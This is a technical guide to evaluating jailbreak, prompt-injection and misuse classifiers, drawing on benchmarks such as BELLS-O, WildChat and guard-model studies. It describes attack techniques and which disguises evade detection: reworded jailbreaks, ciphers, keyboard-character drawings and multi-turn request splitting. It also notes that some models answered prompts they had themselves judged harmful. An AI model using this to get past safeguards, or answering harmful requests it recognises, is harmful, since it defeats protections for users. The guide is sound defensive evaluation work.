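About 53% of the turns in WildChat are in English, and Zhao and colleagues found that users often switch languages within a message. In one of their examples, a user asks in Chinese how to write a paper's "introduction", with that word in English. A study assistant should expect messages like this. They also found that many requests are too vague to answer properly in one go and that users often change the subject midway. About 41% of the conversations have more than one turn, and 3.7% have more than ten. Many follow-ups make no sense without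 the earlier turns, so a labeller has to read the conversation.

The evidence on retries after a refusal is thinner. Zhao and colleagues count how often people reused seven well-known jailbreak prompts, many of them exact copies of text circulating online, but they don't count retries. The most common prompt, a template for explicit fiction, appears 3,903 times from 211 users, or about 18 times each. "Do Anything Now", the best known, appears 2,337 times from 531 users, or about four times each. Some of these repeats must be retries, while others are probably new stories by users for whom the template already worked. Among people who share jailbreaks, Shen and colleagues found 28 accounts that had kept working on their prompts for more than 100 days.

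An evaluator could count retries directly by finding refusals in WildChat and checking whether the user's next message repeats the request. LMSYS-Chat-1M is less useful for following people over time because it has little metadata, as *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes. Even in WildChat, following one person across conversations means relying on scrambled IP addresses. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes, treats its user-level results from WildChat with caution. It also excludes data from September 2024 onwards in WildChat-4.8M, the newer, larger release, because of huge traffic spikes that mostly weren't conversation.

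Cleaned versions of these collections can lack the messages that matter most for testing a jailbreak classifier. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) starts from 478,498 English conversations in WildChat and removes those that ended in an immediate refusal or were tagged as adversarial or explicit. This suits a study of ordinary failures, but an evaluator who reused the remaining sample would be missing most of the jailbreak attempts and many of the refusals that lead to retries.

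### How test sets flatter classifiers

Jailbreak prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection average 555 tokens, while instructions in Dolly, a common source of harmless test prompts, average 110 by Zhao and colleagues' count. If an evaluator took the attacks from the first and the harmless messages from the second, a program that only flagged long messages would probably score fairly well, even though it would flag every student who pasted lecture notes into the study assistant.

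Fomin measured how much a classifier's score depends on training and testing it on data from the same sources. The study uses 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The datasets include jailbreaks, emails with injected instructions, attempts to extract passwords and ordinary requests. The main classifiers are linear probes on the internal activations of language models.

For ordinary cross-validation, Fomin pooled the datasets, split the samples into five parts, and tested each part with a probe trained on the other four. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.996. Fomin then tested each dataset with a probe trained only on the others, after merging one very small dataset with a closely related one. The AUC over all these predictions was 0.912, which means the chance that a random harmless sample scores higher than a random attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Probes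 on three other models also lost between 8.0 and 16.5 points of AUC.

Performance on individual datasets varied much more. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of harmless emails from the Enron archive when it had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it had not, though the two figures come from different samples of the archive. On another dataset, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain plainly harmful requests, but the probe caught 90.8% of one and 42.8% of the other when it had trained without the dataset being tested.

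The likely reason is that the datasets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset a sample came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into parts that are easier to interpret, and 89.1% of the time using raw activations. Eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless samples, so a classifier can label their samples correctly just by recognizing the source.

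Fomin doesn't claim to prove that such shortcuts cause the gap. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, perhaps because other features carried the same information. Single-label datasets can't fully explain the gap, since a 12.5-point accuracy gap remained on five datasets that contain both attacks and harmless samples. Seven standard remedies, such as weighting the datasets differently in training, failed to close the gap.

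These results are about probes, which need access to a model's internals, so the 8-point difference can't be used to adjust the AUC of a vendor's commercial API. But classifiers that read only text can have the same weakness. Lin and colleagues trained a small text classifier on six older toxicity datasets combined, and it caught 5.1% of the jailbreaks in ToxicChat. The same kind of classifier caught 83.5% after training on part of ToxicChat.

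A customer can't repeat Fomin's procedure on a vendor's product, because it involves retraining the classifier. But the customer can write new messages that the vendor has never seen and compare the results with those on public ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) made this comparison for ten downloadable guard models, using 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model overall, was 91.0% accurate on the public prompts and 33.8% accurate on the new ones. All nine models for which Young tabulates both figures did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points.

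Accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison, though, because the public set contains 500 harmless prompts out of 1,300 and the new set only 10 out of 145. LlamaGuard-3-8B lets nearly everything through, so it does well on harmless prompts and badly on attacks. Even if the new attacks were no harder to detect, its overall error rates would imply an accuracy of about 51% on the public set and 27% on the new one. The actual figures were 51.1% and 24.8%, so the smaller share of harmless prompts explains almost the whole drop.

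That explanation doesn't work for Qwen3Guard-8B. The same calculation predicts a drop of about 3 points, but the actual drop was 57. Young's figures imply that the model caught about 90% of the public attacks and between 29% and 36% of the new ones.

Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B may be better choices where new attacks are likely, because they lost the least accuracy. They also had the highest accuracy on the new prompts, at about 50%. But each flagged more than a third of the harmless prompts in the full test, so they may just flag more of everything. That would hardly lower their accuracy on the new set, which has only ten harmless prompts.

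Two more things make it hard to say why detection fell. The new prompts are subtler, since Young framed many of them as business or research questions, so the test can't show whether unfamiliar wording or better disguise caused the drop. Some labels are also debatable. One example of a new prompt asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a computer security student might well ask. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, but that shows only that they applied the same policy. Young suspects that some models had trained on the public prompts but says the test can't prove it.

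Test prompts written by a language model can also favor models from the same family. In the first run of *BELLS-O*, a small Mistral model used as a judge detected about 97% of the harmful prompts, well ahead of every other system. Waibl and colleagues were suspicious because an uncensored Mistral model had written the synthetic part of the test. They had a model from outside the comparison paraphrase the 380 synthetic harmful prompts, and the Mistral judge's detection rate fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores changed little.

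The paraphrasing changed only 380 of the 1,100 harmful prompts, so if the whole three-point drop came from those, detection on them fell by nearly 9 points. Waibl and colleagues think the judge was picking up statistical traces of a related model's writing. The evidence comes from one model in one early run, but the other scores stayed stable, so paraphrasing probably didn't just make the prompts harder.

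Leaving out difficult cases also raises scores. Waibl and colleagues restricted their test of plain requests to prompts that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. That makes the labels more reliable, but it excludes ambiguous prompts, such as many of a toxicology student's questions.

### Collecting messages and pairing them

The company's own traffic is the best starting point, if its privacy terms allow the use. The evaluator should draw messages at random from all traffic. A sample drawn only from messages the existing classifier flagged would omit every attack it missed, so its measured detection rate would be 100%. Personal details should also be removed before anyone labels the text. Zhao and colleagues removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details from WildChat before publishing it.

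A random sample will contain few attacks, so the evaluator has to add some from public collections and write others. Each message needs a record of its source, date, language, length and author, including the model if a model wrote it, so that the evaluator can report scores by source and investigate any source on which the classifier does suspiciously well. A quick check, in the spirit of Fomin's dataset classifier, is to measure how well message length or a simple word-count model separates harmful messages from harmless ones. If either does nearly as well as the product under test, the test set needs revising.

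The best protection against such shortcuts is to build the set in pairs. Each harmful message gets a harmless partner with the same wrapper, language, layout and approximate length, and a similar topic if possible. Waibl and colleagues did something similar when they put 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests through the same 13 jailbreak techniques, but they didn't match the requests one to one. For the study assistant, the pairs should include pasted lecture notes, messages in two languages, and vague follow-ups with the earlier conversation attached. Every request should also appear once without its wrapper, to fill all four rows of the table on intent and form.

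Pairs also show what lies behind a good detection rate. Here are invented results for 200 wrapped pairs.

| | Harmless partner flagged | Harmless partner let through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful message flagged | 110 | 50 |
| Harmful message let through | 5 | 35 |

The detection rate is 80% (160 of 200), but in 110 of those 160 cases the classifier also flagged the harmless partner, so it was probably reacting to the wrapper. It separated the two messages correctly in only 50 pairs, and its false-positive rate is 57.5%.

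The number of different requests matters more than the number of prompts. One set in *BELLS-O* has 9,069 prompts, all made from ten harmful requests and one harmless one, wrapped in hundreds of ways. A false-positive rate from that set measures how classifiers treat variations on a single harmless sentence. Two hundred requests in five wrappers each would be much more informative than ten requests in a hundred wrappers each.

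### Writing fresh prompts

At least some of the test messages should be written after the classifier's release and never posted online. Slightly rewording a public jailbreak can make it much more effective. Shen and colleagues found that the most effective public jailbreaks had a success rate of 0.477 after a ChatGPT update in November 2023, which rose to 0.857 when they altered 10% of the words. They were testing a model's own safeguards, not a separate classifier, but a classifier that has memorized public prompts would have the same problem.

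Young's study suggests some precautions. The fresh messages should contain the same share of harmless ones as the public messages, and the evaluator should compare detection rates and false-positive rates, not accuracy. Some fresh attacks should be as blunt as the public ones. If the classifier misses only the subtle attacks, disguise is the problem, but if it misses the blunt ones too, it probably depends on familiar wording. Several people should write the fresh attacks, because one author tends to return to the same few ideas, and they should write without seeing the classifier's verdicts.

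A language model can help draft prompts, as long as it isn't related to any classifier or judge in the comparison. Waibl and colleagues aimed for a mix of 30% handwritten, 40% external and 30% synthetic prompts in each harm category. Even after paraphrasing, the synthetic prompts were slightly easier than the rest for 20 of 24 systems, so they are worth scoring separately.

The evaluator should check the vendor's terms before sending any attacks. Young left out commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing. A paying customer can ask for written permission.

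### Labelling the messages

Two people should label each message "harmful", "harmless" or "borderline" according to a written policy, without seeing the classifier's output or each other's labels. It is better to report borderline messages separately than to force them into one of the other two categories and then count the classifier's disagreement as an error.

Lin and colleagues cut their labelling by about 60% by using Perspective API, an older toxicity detector, to set aside messages that looked clearly harmless. In a trial, this missed only one toxic message in 48. But the toxic messages such a tool misses may be the well-disguised ones, which another classifier might also miss. Evaluators who use this method should have people read a random sample of the messages the tool set aside.

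Relying on one tool for all the labels is worse. In WildChat, OpenAI's Moderation and Detoxify together flagged 10.46% of user messages as toxic, but they agreed on only 3.73%. Moderation flagged 6.05%, and Detoxify alone flagged the other 4.41%. When Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one tool had flagged, they judged most of the flags to be correct. If Moderation had supplied all the labels, a classifier's correct detections among the messages flagged only by Detoxify would have counted as false alarms.

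The same applies to any model related to the product under test. Mariaccia and colleagues used GPT-4 for the first round of labelling, and GPT-4 then came first in their ranking. Two experts had reviewed the labels and the researchers took other precautions, but they acknowledge that GPT-4 may have had a slight advantage.

### Holding part of the set back

The evaluator should split the finished test set in two. The first part is for choosing a threshold, fixing mistakes in the test program and, if the classifier is a general model, adjusting its instructions. The evaluator should leave the second part untouched until those choices are final, and report only the score on that part.

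All versions of a request should stay on the same side of the split, and so should all messages from one user. A random split of messages could put the same request on both sides in different wrappers. At least one whole source should appear only in the held-back part, to show whether a threshold chosen on some sources works on another. This is the part of Fomin's test that a customer can still run without controlling what the vendor trained on.

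The held-back part should also stay private. Mariaccia and colleagues don't publish their full dataset, partly to stop developers from tuning their products to it. The vendor of a hosted classifier sees the messages sent to it and may keep them, so the evaluator should find out how long the vendor stores requests and whether it trains on them. If the vendor trains on them, the company should set aside some messages for later retests and send them to no one until then.

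## Testing single requests

The simplest test sends the classifier one message at a time and records each verdict. This is close to live use for products that receive only the newest message. For other products, it gives a baseline for the later tests on conversations.

### Sending each request in several versions

The test set pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic. The evaluator sends every request in several versions, making the same changes to both requests in a pair.

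1. Send the request plainly, in a sentence or two.
2. Send a few rewordings with the same meaning: shorter, more formal, or with the typing mistakes students make.
3. Send restructured versions, for example with the request inside a table, at the end of a page of pasted notes, or in another language that students use.
4. Send the request in a wrapper from each jailbreak family the company wants to cover.
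5. If the live application passes documents to the classifier, send the plain request again with a harmless document attached.

For each call, the evaluator records the verdict, the score if there is one, the response time and any error.

The next step is to compare the classifier's verdicts on a plain and a reworded version of the same request. Here are invented counts for 200 harmful requests, each sent once in each version.

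| | Reworded version flagged | Reworded version let through |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version flagged | 150 | 30 |
| Plain version let through | 6 | 14 |

The detection rate falls from 90% to 78% after rewording. Only the 36 requests whose verdict changed are evidence of rewording's effect. If rewording made no difference, about half of those 36 should change from caught to missed and half from missed to caught. A split at least as uneven as the observed 30 to 6 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. This method is McNemar's test, the standard way to compare two sets of yes-or-no results on the same items. It can also compare two products on the same requests.

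The evaluator needs the results on the paired harmless requests to interpret the fall in detection. If the classifier flagged 20 of the 200 harmless requests when they were plain and only 4 after rewording, then rewording lowers its scores for both kinds of request, and a lower threshold might recover much of the lost detection. If it flagged 20 both times, rewording has made harmful requests harder to tell from harmless ones, and a lower threshold will catch more attacks only by flagging more harmless requests.

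Waibl and colleagues calculated how much information a test set loses when many prompts share a few base requests (the requests before any wrapping). The *BELLS-O* set built from ten harmful requests has 8,233 harmful prompts, but the clustering multiplies the statistical variance by about 53, so the set is only as informative as roughly 155 independent prompts. Their own jailbreak set has 5,507 harmful prompts from 620 base requests. Clustering typically multiplies its variance by 1.8, so it is as informative as about 3,000 independent prompts.

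Measuring a false-positive rate precisely takes many harmless requests. Waibl and colleagues point out that a classifier with no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts could still have a true rate as high as 1.3%. By the same formula, lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,800 harmless requests with no false alarms. Repeating the same requests helps much less, because the results vary little between runs. When Waibl and colleagues ran plain requests five times, each system's accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 0.74 percentage points.

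Some calls to a classifier return no verdict. In *BELLS-O*, the open model gpt-oss-20b gave no usable answer on 19.7% of plain requests, mostly because it wrote a refusal instead of a label. Waibl and colleagues leave such answers out of their rates, which is reasonable for comparing how well models judge requests. But a live application must still block or allow the message, so the evaluator should count a missing verdict as a block or a pass, depending on what the application would do.

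### Why prompts tuned against one model make a poor test

Automated search produces some well-known attacks. A program repeatedly changes a prompt, either by using calculations on the target model's internals or by having a second language model rewrite it, until the target gives a forbidden answer. Public benchmarks contain many such prompts, and testers sometimes run them through a classifier to get a quick score.

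The search selects prompts for their effect on one target model, but a classifier should flag a harmful attempt whether or not it would have worked. A different target would also have produced different prompts and possibly a different ranking of classifiers. A guard model from the same family as the target may do worse than other classifiers simply because the search exploited weaknesses the two models share. Waibl and colleagues call this target-model contamination and exclude prompts found this way, keeping only fixed examples of the patterns those prompts follow.

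Repeated rewriting can also change what a prompt asks for. In an example from Mariaccia and colleagues, an attacker model turns a blunt request into a request for help with a novel. After several rounds, a prompt may no longer ask for anything the company forbids, and a classifier would be right to let it through. This may partly explain a strange result in their earlier benchmark, BELLS, which included 60 harmful prompts of this type. According to the *BELLS Leaderboard* from CeSIA, the French AI safety centre behind both benchmarks, LLM Guard flagged all of them and NVIDIA's NeMo flagged 25.6%, although NeMo was far better at recognizing plain harmful requests.

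Excluding tuned prompts makes a test less realistic, because real attackers tune their prompts and may do so against the classifier itself. In *BELLS-O*, the median system caught 90.2% of requests with a nonsense suffix, but the suffixes were ready-made imitations, so the figure is weak evidence of how well a system would catch a suffix that someone has optimized. A company that expects determined attackers should also have skilled people adapt their attacks to the live system, and report that result separately.

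### General models against five products in 2025

Mariaccia and colleagues compared five products (NeMo, Lakera Guard, LLM Guard, LangKit and the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard) with six general models. They asked the general models to answer 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one. The plain part of the test had 330 harmless, 330 borderline and 330 harmful prompts. The jailbreak part had more than 5,000 prompts, most of them requests inside story or role-play templates.

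Two column headings in the paper's main table appear to be swapped. The table lists a "detection rate" of 79.9% and an "adversarial detection rate" of 0.2% for LLM Guard, which would mean that it catches plain requests and misses jailbreaks. But CeSIA and the rest of the paper give these two figures the other way round. In a second table, which covers only plain requests, LLM Guard detects nothing in nine of eleven harm categories and 3.3% in the other two. Lakera's eleven figures in that table average 66.5%, which matches its "adversarial" figure in the main table. The results below have the headings corrected.

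| System | Plain harmful requests flagged | Harmful jailbreaks flagged | Plain harmless requests flagged | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
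| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

The swap doesn't affect the ranking, because the BELLS score gives each detection rate a weight of one quarter and avoiding false alarms the other half. All six general models scored higher than all five products, but the narrowest gap, between Mistral Large and NeMo, is 0.005, well within the margin of error. NeMo is also an odd example of a specialised product, since the version tested was GPT-3.5 with a long set of instructions.

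LLM Guard's BELLS score was 0.700, while a classifier that never flagged anything would get 0.5. The score also leaves out harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers. CeSIA reports that LLM Guard flagged 80% of these, almost the same share as for harmful requests in wrappers, so it was detecting only the wrappers. Wrappers also made other systems worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Lakera's flag rate was 55 percentage points higher on harmful requests than on harmless ones when the requests were plain, but only 12 points higher when they were in wrappers. The gap shrank from 68 points to 7 for NeMo and from 83 to 54 for GPT-4.

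Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that detecting misuse requires the general abilities of a large model. The evidence for this was weaker than the ranking suggests, because LLM Guard and Prompt Guard detect the form of a jailbreak and were unlikely to catch plain requests. The study tested Llama Guard 4, its only guard model for harmful content, on just the plain requests.

Large models often answered prompts that they had classified as harmful when asked separately, which supports using a separate judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in up to 30% of cases, and Mistral Large did it in more than half. These models are now old, and the rates have probably changed.

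### Plain requests in BELLS-O

*BELLS-O*, the successor to BELLS, is by far the most useful independent source on single requests. The latest version covers 33 systems from 17 developers and reports detection rate, false-positive rate, latency (the time per verdict) and cost separately, without combining them into one score. The earlier conference abstract lists 28 systems and describes specialised classifiers as about ten times cheaper on plain content. The latest version drops that claim and says that cost depends more on how a company runs the model than on the type of model.

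The test of plain requests has 1,100 harmful prompts in eleven categories and 300 harmless ones. The best specialised classifiers and the best general models performed about equally well.

| System | Type | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Seconds per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | Guard model | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General model | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
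| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | Guard model | 93.1% | 0.3% | 0.19 |
| Ministral 3B | General model | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 |
| Lakera Guard, default policy | Specialised service | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Specialised service | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General model | 74.0% | 0.0% | not measured |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Guard model | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 |
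| ShieldGemma 2B | Guard model | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 |

The differences within each type are much larger than the difference between the best specialised classifier and the best general model. The claim that specialised classifiers match general models therefore applies only to the top few products, and a company can't assume it holds for the one it rents.

Results also depend heavily on settings. Qwen3Guard sorts prompts into safe, unsafe and "controversial", and its 94.9% detection rate counts controversial prompts as flagged. If only unsafe prompts count as flagged, the rate is 82.3%. For a general model, results depend on the wording of the instruction. When Waibl and colleagues replaced their short instruction with a longer one, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 74.5% to 84.5%, but that of GPT-5.2 fell from 93.9% to 86.1%. The table uses the short instruction for every model,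 so it understates the accuracy Claude can reach. Someone choosing a judge should try several instructions on the tuning part of the test set before comparing models.

An average over eleven categories can hide a gap in coverage. Microsoft's analyze-text service, which checks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, caught 52.9% of harmful requests in a single run. It caught 90% or more of the hateful, sexual and self-harm requests, but only 7% of those about computer crime. Prompt Shields, a separate Microsoft service, wasn't in the comparison.

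For the study assistant, "integrity and quality" and self-harm deserve a close look. "Integrity and quality", which includes plagiarism and other academic dishonesty, was the hardest category on average, with a mean detection rate of 65.7%. GPT-5.2 caught 66.6% of self-harm requests, compared with 89.5% overall. Each category has only 100 harmful prompts, so the margin of error is up to about nine points either way, but these gaps are larger than that.

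The benchmark also tests classifiers on a model's answers, using 1,000 harmful exchanges and 300 harmless ones. Some systems did far better on exchanges than on requests alone. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, caught 64.6% of harmful requests and 92.1% of harmful exchanges. A detailed answer can make clear a purpose that the question left vague. But an uncensored model wrote the test answers under instructions to be as harmful as possible, so a real assistant's answers would probably be harder to judge.

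### Jailbreaks in BELLS-O

To test jailbreaks, Waibl and colleagues put 720 base requests through nine slots covering their 13 techniques, which left 6,406 prompts after they removed 74 translations into rare languages that failed quality checks. The techniques fall into three broad groups: disguising the text, framing the request with a story or false authority, and burying it among harmless questions. The team also used the set built from ten harmful requests and two public collections, and ran 14 general models and five dedicated detectors once on every prompt.

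Here the order reversed, and general models usually did better. Detection rates below are averages over the four sets, and false-positive rates are averages over the three that include harmless prompts.

| System | Type | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard, default policy | Dedicated detector | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General model | 88.2% | 14.7% |
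| GPT-5.4 | General model | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | General model | 81.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General model | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| PIGuard | Dedicated detector | 72.7% | 58.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | General model | 68.2% | 6.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | Dedicated detector | about 52% | about 31% |

Lakera Guard has the highest detection rate, so it would rank first in any comparison that left out false positives, but it flagged more than four-fifths of harmless requests in jailbreak form. Because there are only five dedicated detectors, their median false-positive rate of 50.4% is simply LLM Guard's rate, and individual rates range from about 26% to 82%. The median for general models was 14.2%.

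Each average false-positive rate combines three figures, one of which comes from the set whose harmless prompts all wrap a single sentence. Leaving that figure out changes the result for Prompt Guard 2, whose larger version then flags about 21% of harmless prompts, close to GPT-5.2's 20%. Lakera Guard still flags about 75%. So some dedicated detectors do raise more false alarms than general models, but Prompt Guard 2's main weakness is missed attacks.

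Newer and larger general models mostly had fewer false alarms but didn't catch more attacks. GPT-5.4 flagged fewer harmless prompts than GPT-5.2 but missed more harmful ones, and Ministral 14B differed from Ministral 3B in the same way. So a company can't choose a judge by its ranking in general ability. The newest model tested was GPT-5.4, from March 2026, so anyone choosing among later models needs to run the test again.

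Anthropic runs its own safety classifiers in front of its models, and when Waibl and colleagues tested Claude as a judge, these classifiers sometimes stopped the call before the model could give a verdict. The researchers counted these stops as flags. Without them, the false-positive rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 would be 3.5% instead of 14.4%, so most of its false alarms came from a classifier they hadn't meant to test. The same problem could affect any company that uses a rented model as a judge.

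### How the labelling policy affects these results

*BELLS-O* scores intent, and its jailbreak results would look quite different under a form policy. All 6,406 prompts in its own jailbreak set have a wrapper, so under that policy a classifier should flag every one. Lakera Guard flagged 85.7% of the harmful prompts and 53.6% of the harmless ones, which would give it a detection rate of 81%. GPT-5.2 flagged 84.4% and 7.8%, which would give it 74%. Lakera Guard would go from by far the worse product to the better one. The false-positive rate could not be measured, because the set would contain no prompts that a classifier should let through.

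Lakera also flagged 20.3% of harmless requests that had no wrapper, and those flags are false alarms under either policy. All of these figures are for its default settings, and a customer who can adjust them may find a better balance.

The policy may also have lowered the general models' detection rates. Dedicated detectors had the higher median on only one jailbreak set, 91.8% to about 73%. That set was Shen and colleagues' collection of shared prompts, whose labels are based on form. A general model used to judge harm could reasonably classify an empty template as harmless, and the benchmark would count that as a miss.

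### Prompt injection and the hardest disguise

Prompt injection was the one area where the general models did not lead. On two public sets of injected instructions, PIGuard caught 92.1% with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, and Lakera Guard caught 95.6% with a false-positive rate of 14.4%. No general model caught more than 69.2%.

Most of that lead comes from one of the two sets, where many of the injected instructions would do little harm. Waibl and colleagues asked the general models whether a prompt was harmful, not whether it contained an injection, so a model that correctly called a mild injection harmless was marked as missing it. On the other set, GPT-5.2 caught 96.0% and PIGuard 99.0%. A company that wants a general model to catch injections should ask it to look for them, and then test that instruction. PIGuard looks like a good injection detector but a poor jailbreak detector, so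 a single score for "attacks" would misrepresent it.

Detection was weakest for requests drawn as pictures made of keyboard characters. The median detection rate was 11.6%, and 17 of the 19 systems caught less than half. PIGuard and LLM Guard caught 90% and 100%, but they also flagged 88% and 100% of harmless requests drawn the same way, so they were flagging the drawings regardless of what they asked for. Flagging such drawings may be acceptable for the study assistant, since few students have a reason to send them, though a computing student might.

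A low detection rate here isn't necessarily dangerous. If the classifier can't read the drawing, the assistant's own model may not be able to read it either, and then there is no harmful answer to prevent. The test of the full application can show whether the model gives one.

Requests in structured data formats had the opposite problem. The median system caught 96.0% of the harmful ones but also flagged 46.0% of the harmless ones. Students who paste in configuration files or code could have harmless requests flagged every day. If a report gave only detection rates by family, this family would appear to be one of those the classifiers handle best.

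### Speed and cost

The typical specialised classifier was about five times faster than the typical general model on plain content, and up to 37 times faster on the jailbreak sets. Part of this gap arises because Waibl and colleagues timed downloadable models without network delay. Among services called over the internet, the specialised ones were about three times faster. A student would notice an extra second before each answer, but the application can run the check while the model is writing.

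Cost is harder to compare. At the benchmark's prices for plain requests, checking the study assistant's 100,000 daily messages would cost about $49 a day with GPT-5.2 and about $6 with gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3Guard would cost about $13 if the company paid only for the GPU time it used and processed one message at a time, or about 40 cents with large batches on a cheaper GPU. But reserving that cheaper GPU around the clock costs $36 a day ($1.50 an hour), even if it is idle most of the time. For a company this size, gpt-oss-120b might well be the cheapest option, unless the company already has a GPU to share. Longer messages would raise these costs.

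### The same requests before and after an attack

In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran a before-and-after comparison of four existing classifiers: Llama Guard, OpenAI Moderation, Perspective API and a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. They started from a customer-service assistant for the toll-road operator Transurban. They used more than 22,000 prompts in all and ten attack methods, including ciphers, translation and role-play templates.

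They report that detection by Llama Guard and OpenAI Moderation fell by between 24% and 37% when the harmful prompts included an attack. Llama Guard, the best of the four, caught 57.65% of the attacks. The drop is more informative than the detection rate alone because it separates the effect of the attack from a classifier's general weakness on harmful content.

*BELLS-O* suggests that framing a harmful request doesn't always make it harder to catch. GPT-5.2 caught 89.5% of plain harmful requests but 95.0% of those framed with stories, role-play or false authority. The two tests share only some of their base requests, so these rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, a strange frame may make a harmful purpose easier to notice, at least for a capable model. Framing also raised GPT-5.2's false-positive rate to 19%, so some of the gain probably comes from the model flagging the frame itself.

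Yang and colleagues also built their own classifier by giving Llama Guard a small amount of extra training on jailbreak templates and adding a step that decodes or translates disguised text before classification. The training alone raised detection from 57.65% to 91.67%, and the decoding alone added about 19 points. Decoding is attractive because it removes the disguise without training the classifier to treat disguise as a sign of harm. The gain from training is harder to interpret. If the training and test prompts use the same templates, much of the gain could disappear on new ones, as happened with the probes in Fomin's study.

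The new classifier's headline figures also seem inconsistent. Its detection rate is 92.09%, and its overall score, a geometric mean that combines detection with false alarms, is 96.44%. If the second term in the mean is the share of safe prompts that the classifier lets through, which fits the figures for Llama Guard, the score could be at most 95.96%, even with no false alarms. One of the two numbers is probably a mistake. This makes little difference to the comparison with Llama Guard, but it is a reason to rerun the test before relying on the exact figures.

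### Vendors' scores beside independent ones

Meta's Prompt Guard is the clearest case in which both the developer and outsiders have published scores for the same version of a product.

| Version | Meta's own result | Independent results |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 21.2% detection at 1% false positives | Mariaccia and colleagues: 54.5% of jailbreaks, with 0.6% of plain harmless requests flagged |
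| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 97.5% detection at 1% false positives | Waibl and colleagues: about 52% of jailbreaks, with about 31% of harmless requests in jailbreak form flagged |

The second version was much better than the first by Meta's figures. It scored no better in independent testing, but the two outside tests used different prompts, so they can't measure the change between versions. The outside result for the first version was higher than Meta's, so vendor bias alone doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

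The results for individual sets explain most of the disagreement over Prompt Guard 2. It caught 93.1% of the jailbreak prompts shared online and 93.5% of one set of prompt injections, both close to Meta's figure of 97.5%. On the benchmark's own jailbreak set, it caught only about 18%. The shared prompts are full of the explicit overrides that Meta built the product to flag, but a harmful question written in code or a rare language may not contain any. Meta's figure is believable for attacks that use such overrides, but it is not a useful guide for a company that expects other kinds.

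Other vendor scores have no direct counterpart. OpenAI publishes results for the jailbreak check in its Guardrails library, but Waibl and colleagues tested OpenAI's models with their own short instruction, so their figures can't be used to check OpenAI's. Vendors also publish comparisons with their competitors. Waibl and colleagues mention an index from the company Guardrails AI in which its own products lead most categories. This could be an honest result, since a company naturally designs its product and its test around the same priorities, but a customer's priorities may differ.

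Any of these scores can also go out of date without notice. Waibl and colleagues compared their results on plain requests with a run from about six months earlier. Lakera Guard's false-positive rate had risen from 16.0% to 20.3%, most likely because the vendor had updated it. GPT-5.2's detection rate had fallen by 4.3 points for no reason they could find, even though they had requested the same dated version of the model. Evaluators of hosted classifiers should put the test date beside every score and resend the same few hundred requests each month.

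## Testing whole conversations

A student pastes a statistics question into the study assistant and mentions that it comes from a take-home exam due at midnight. She asks which method applies, then what the first step is, then whether her working is right, then what to do next. A tutor would answer any one of these messages, but after nine of them the assistant has done most of her exam. If another student asks the same nine questions about a past paper while revising, the company has no reason to stop him.

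In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) define this kind of failure as a conversation that breaks the policy as a whole, where every message scores below the threshold when judged alone but a score that uses the history exceeds its own threshold. They describe how a user can cause this by dividing a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts, wearing down the model's refusals, collecting facts about a person that are sensitive only in combination, changing the goal in small steps, or planting text early on that influences later answers. In education, they expect the usual problem to be a gradual shift from hints to full solutions.

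The evaluator has to read the whole conversation and label it separately from its messages. A rule that calls a conversation harmful whenever any of its messages is harmful would miss the student with the exam, because none of her messages is harmful on its own. It would also flag a literature student who pastes in a threatening letter from a novel after explaining where it comes from.

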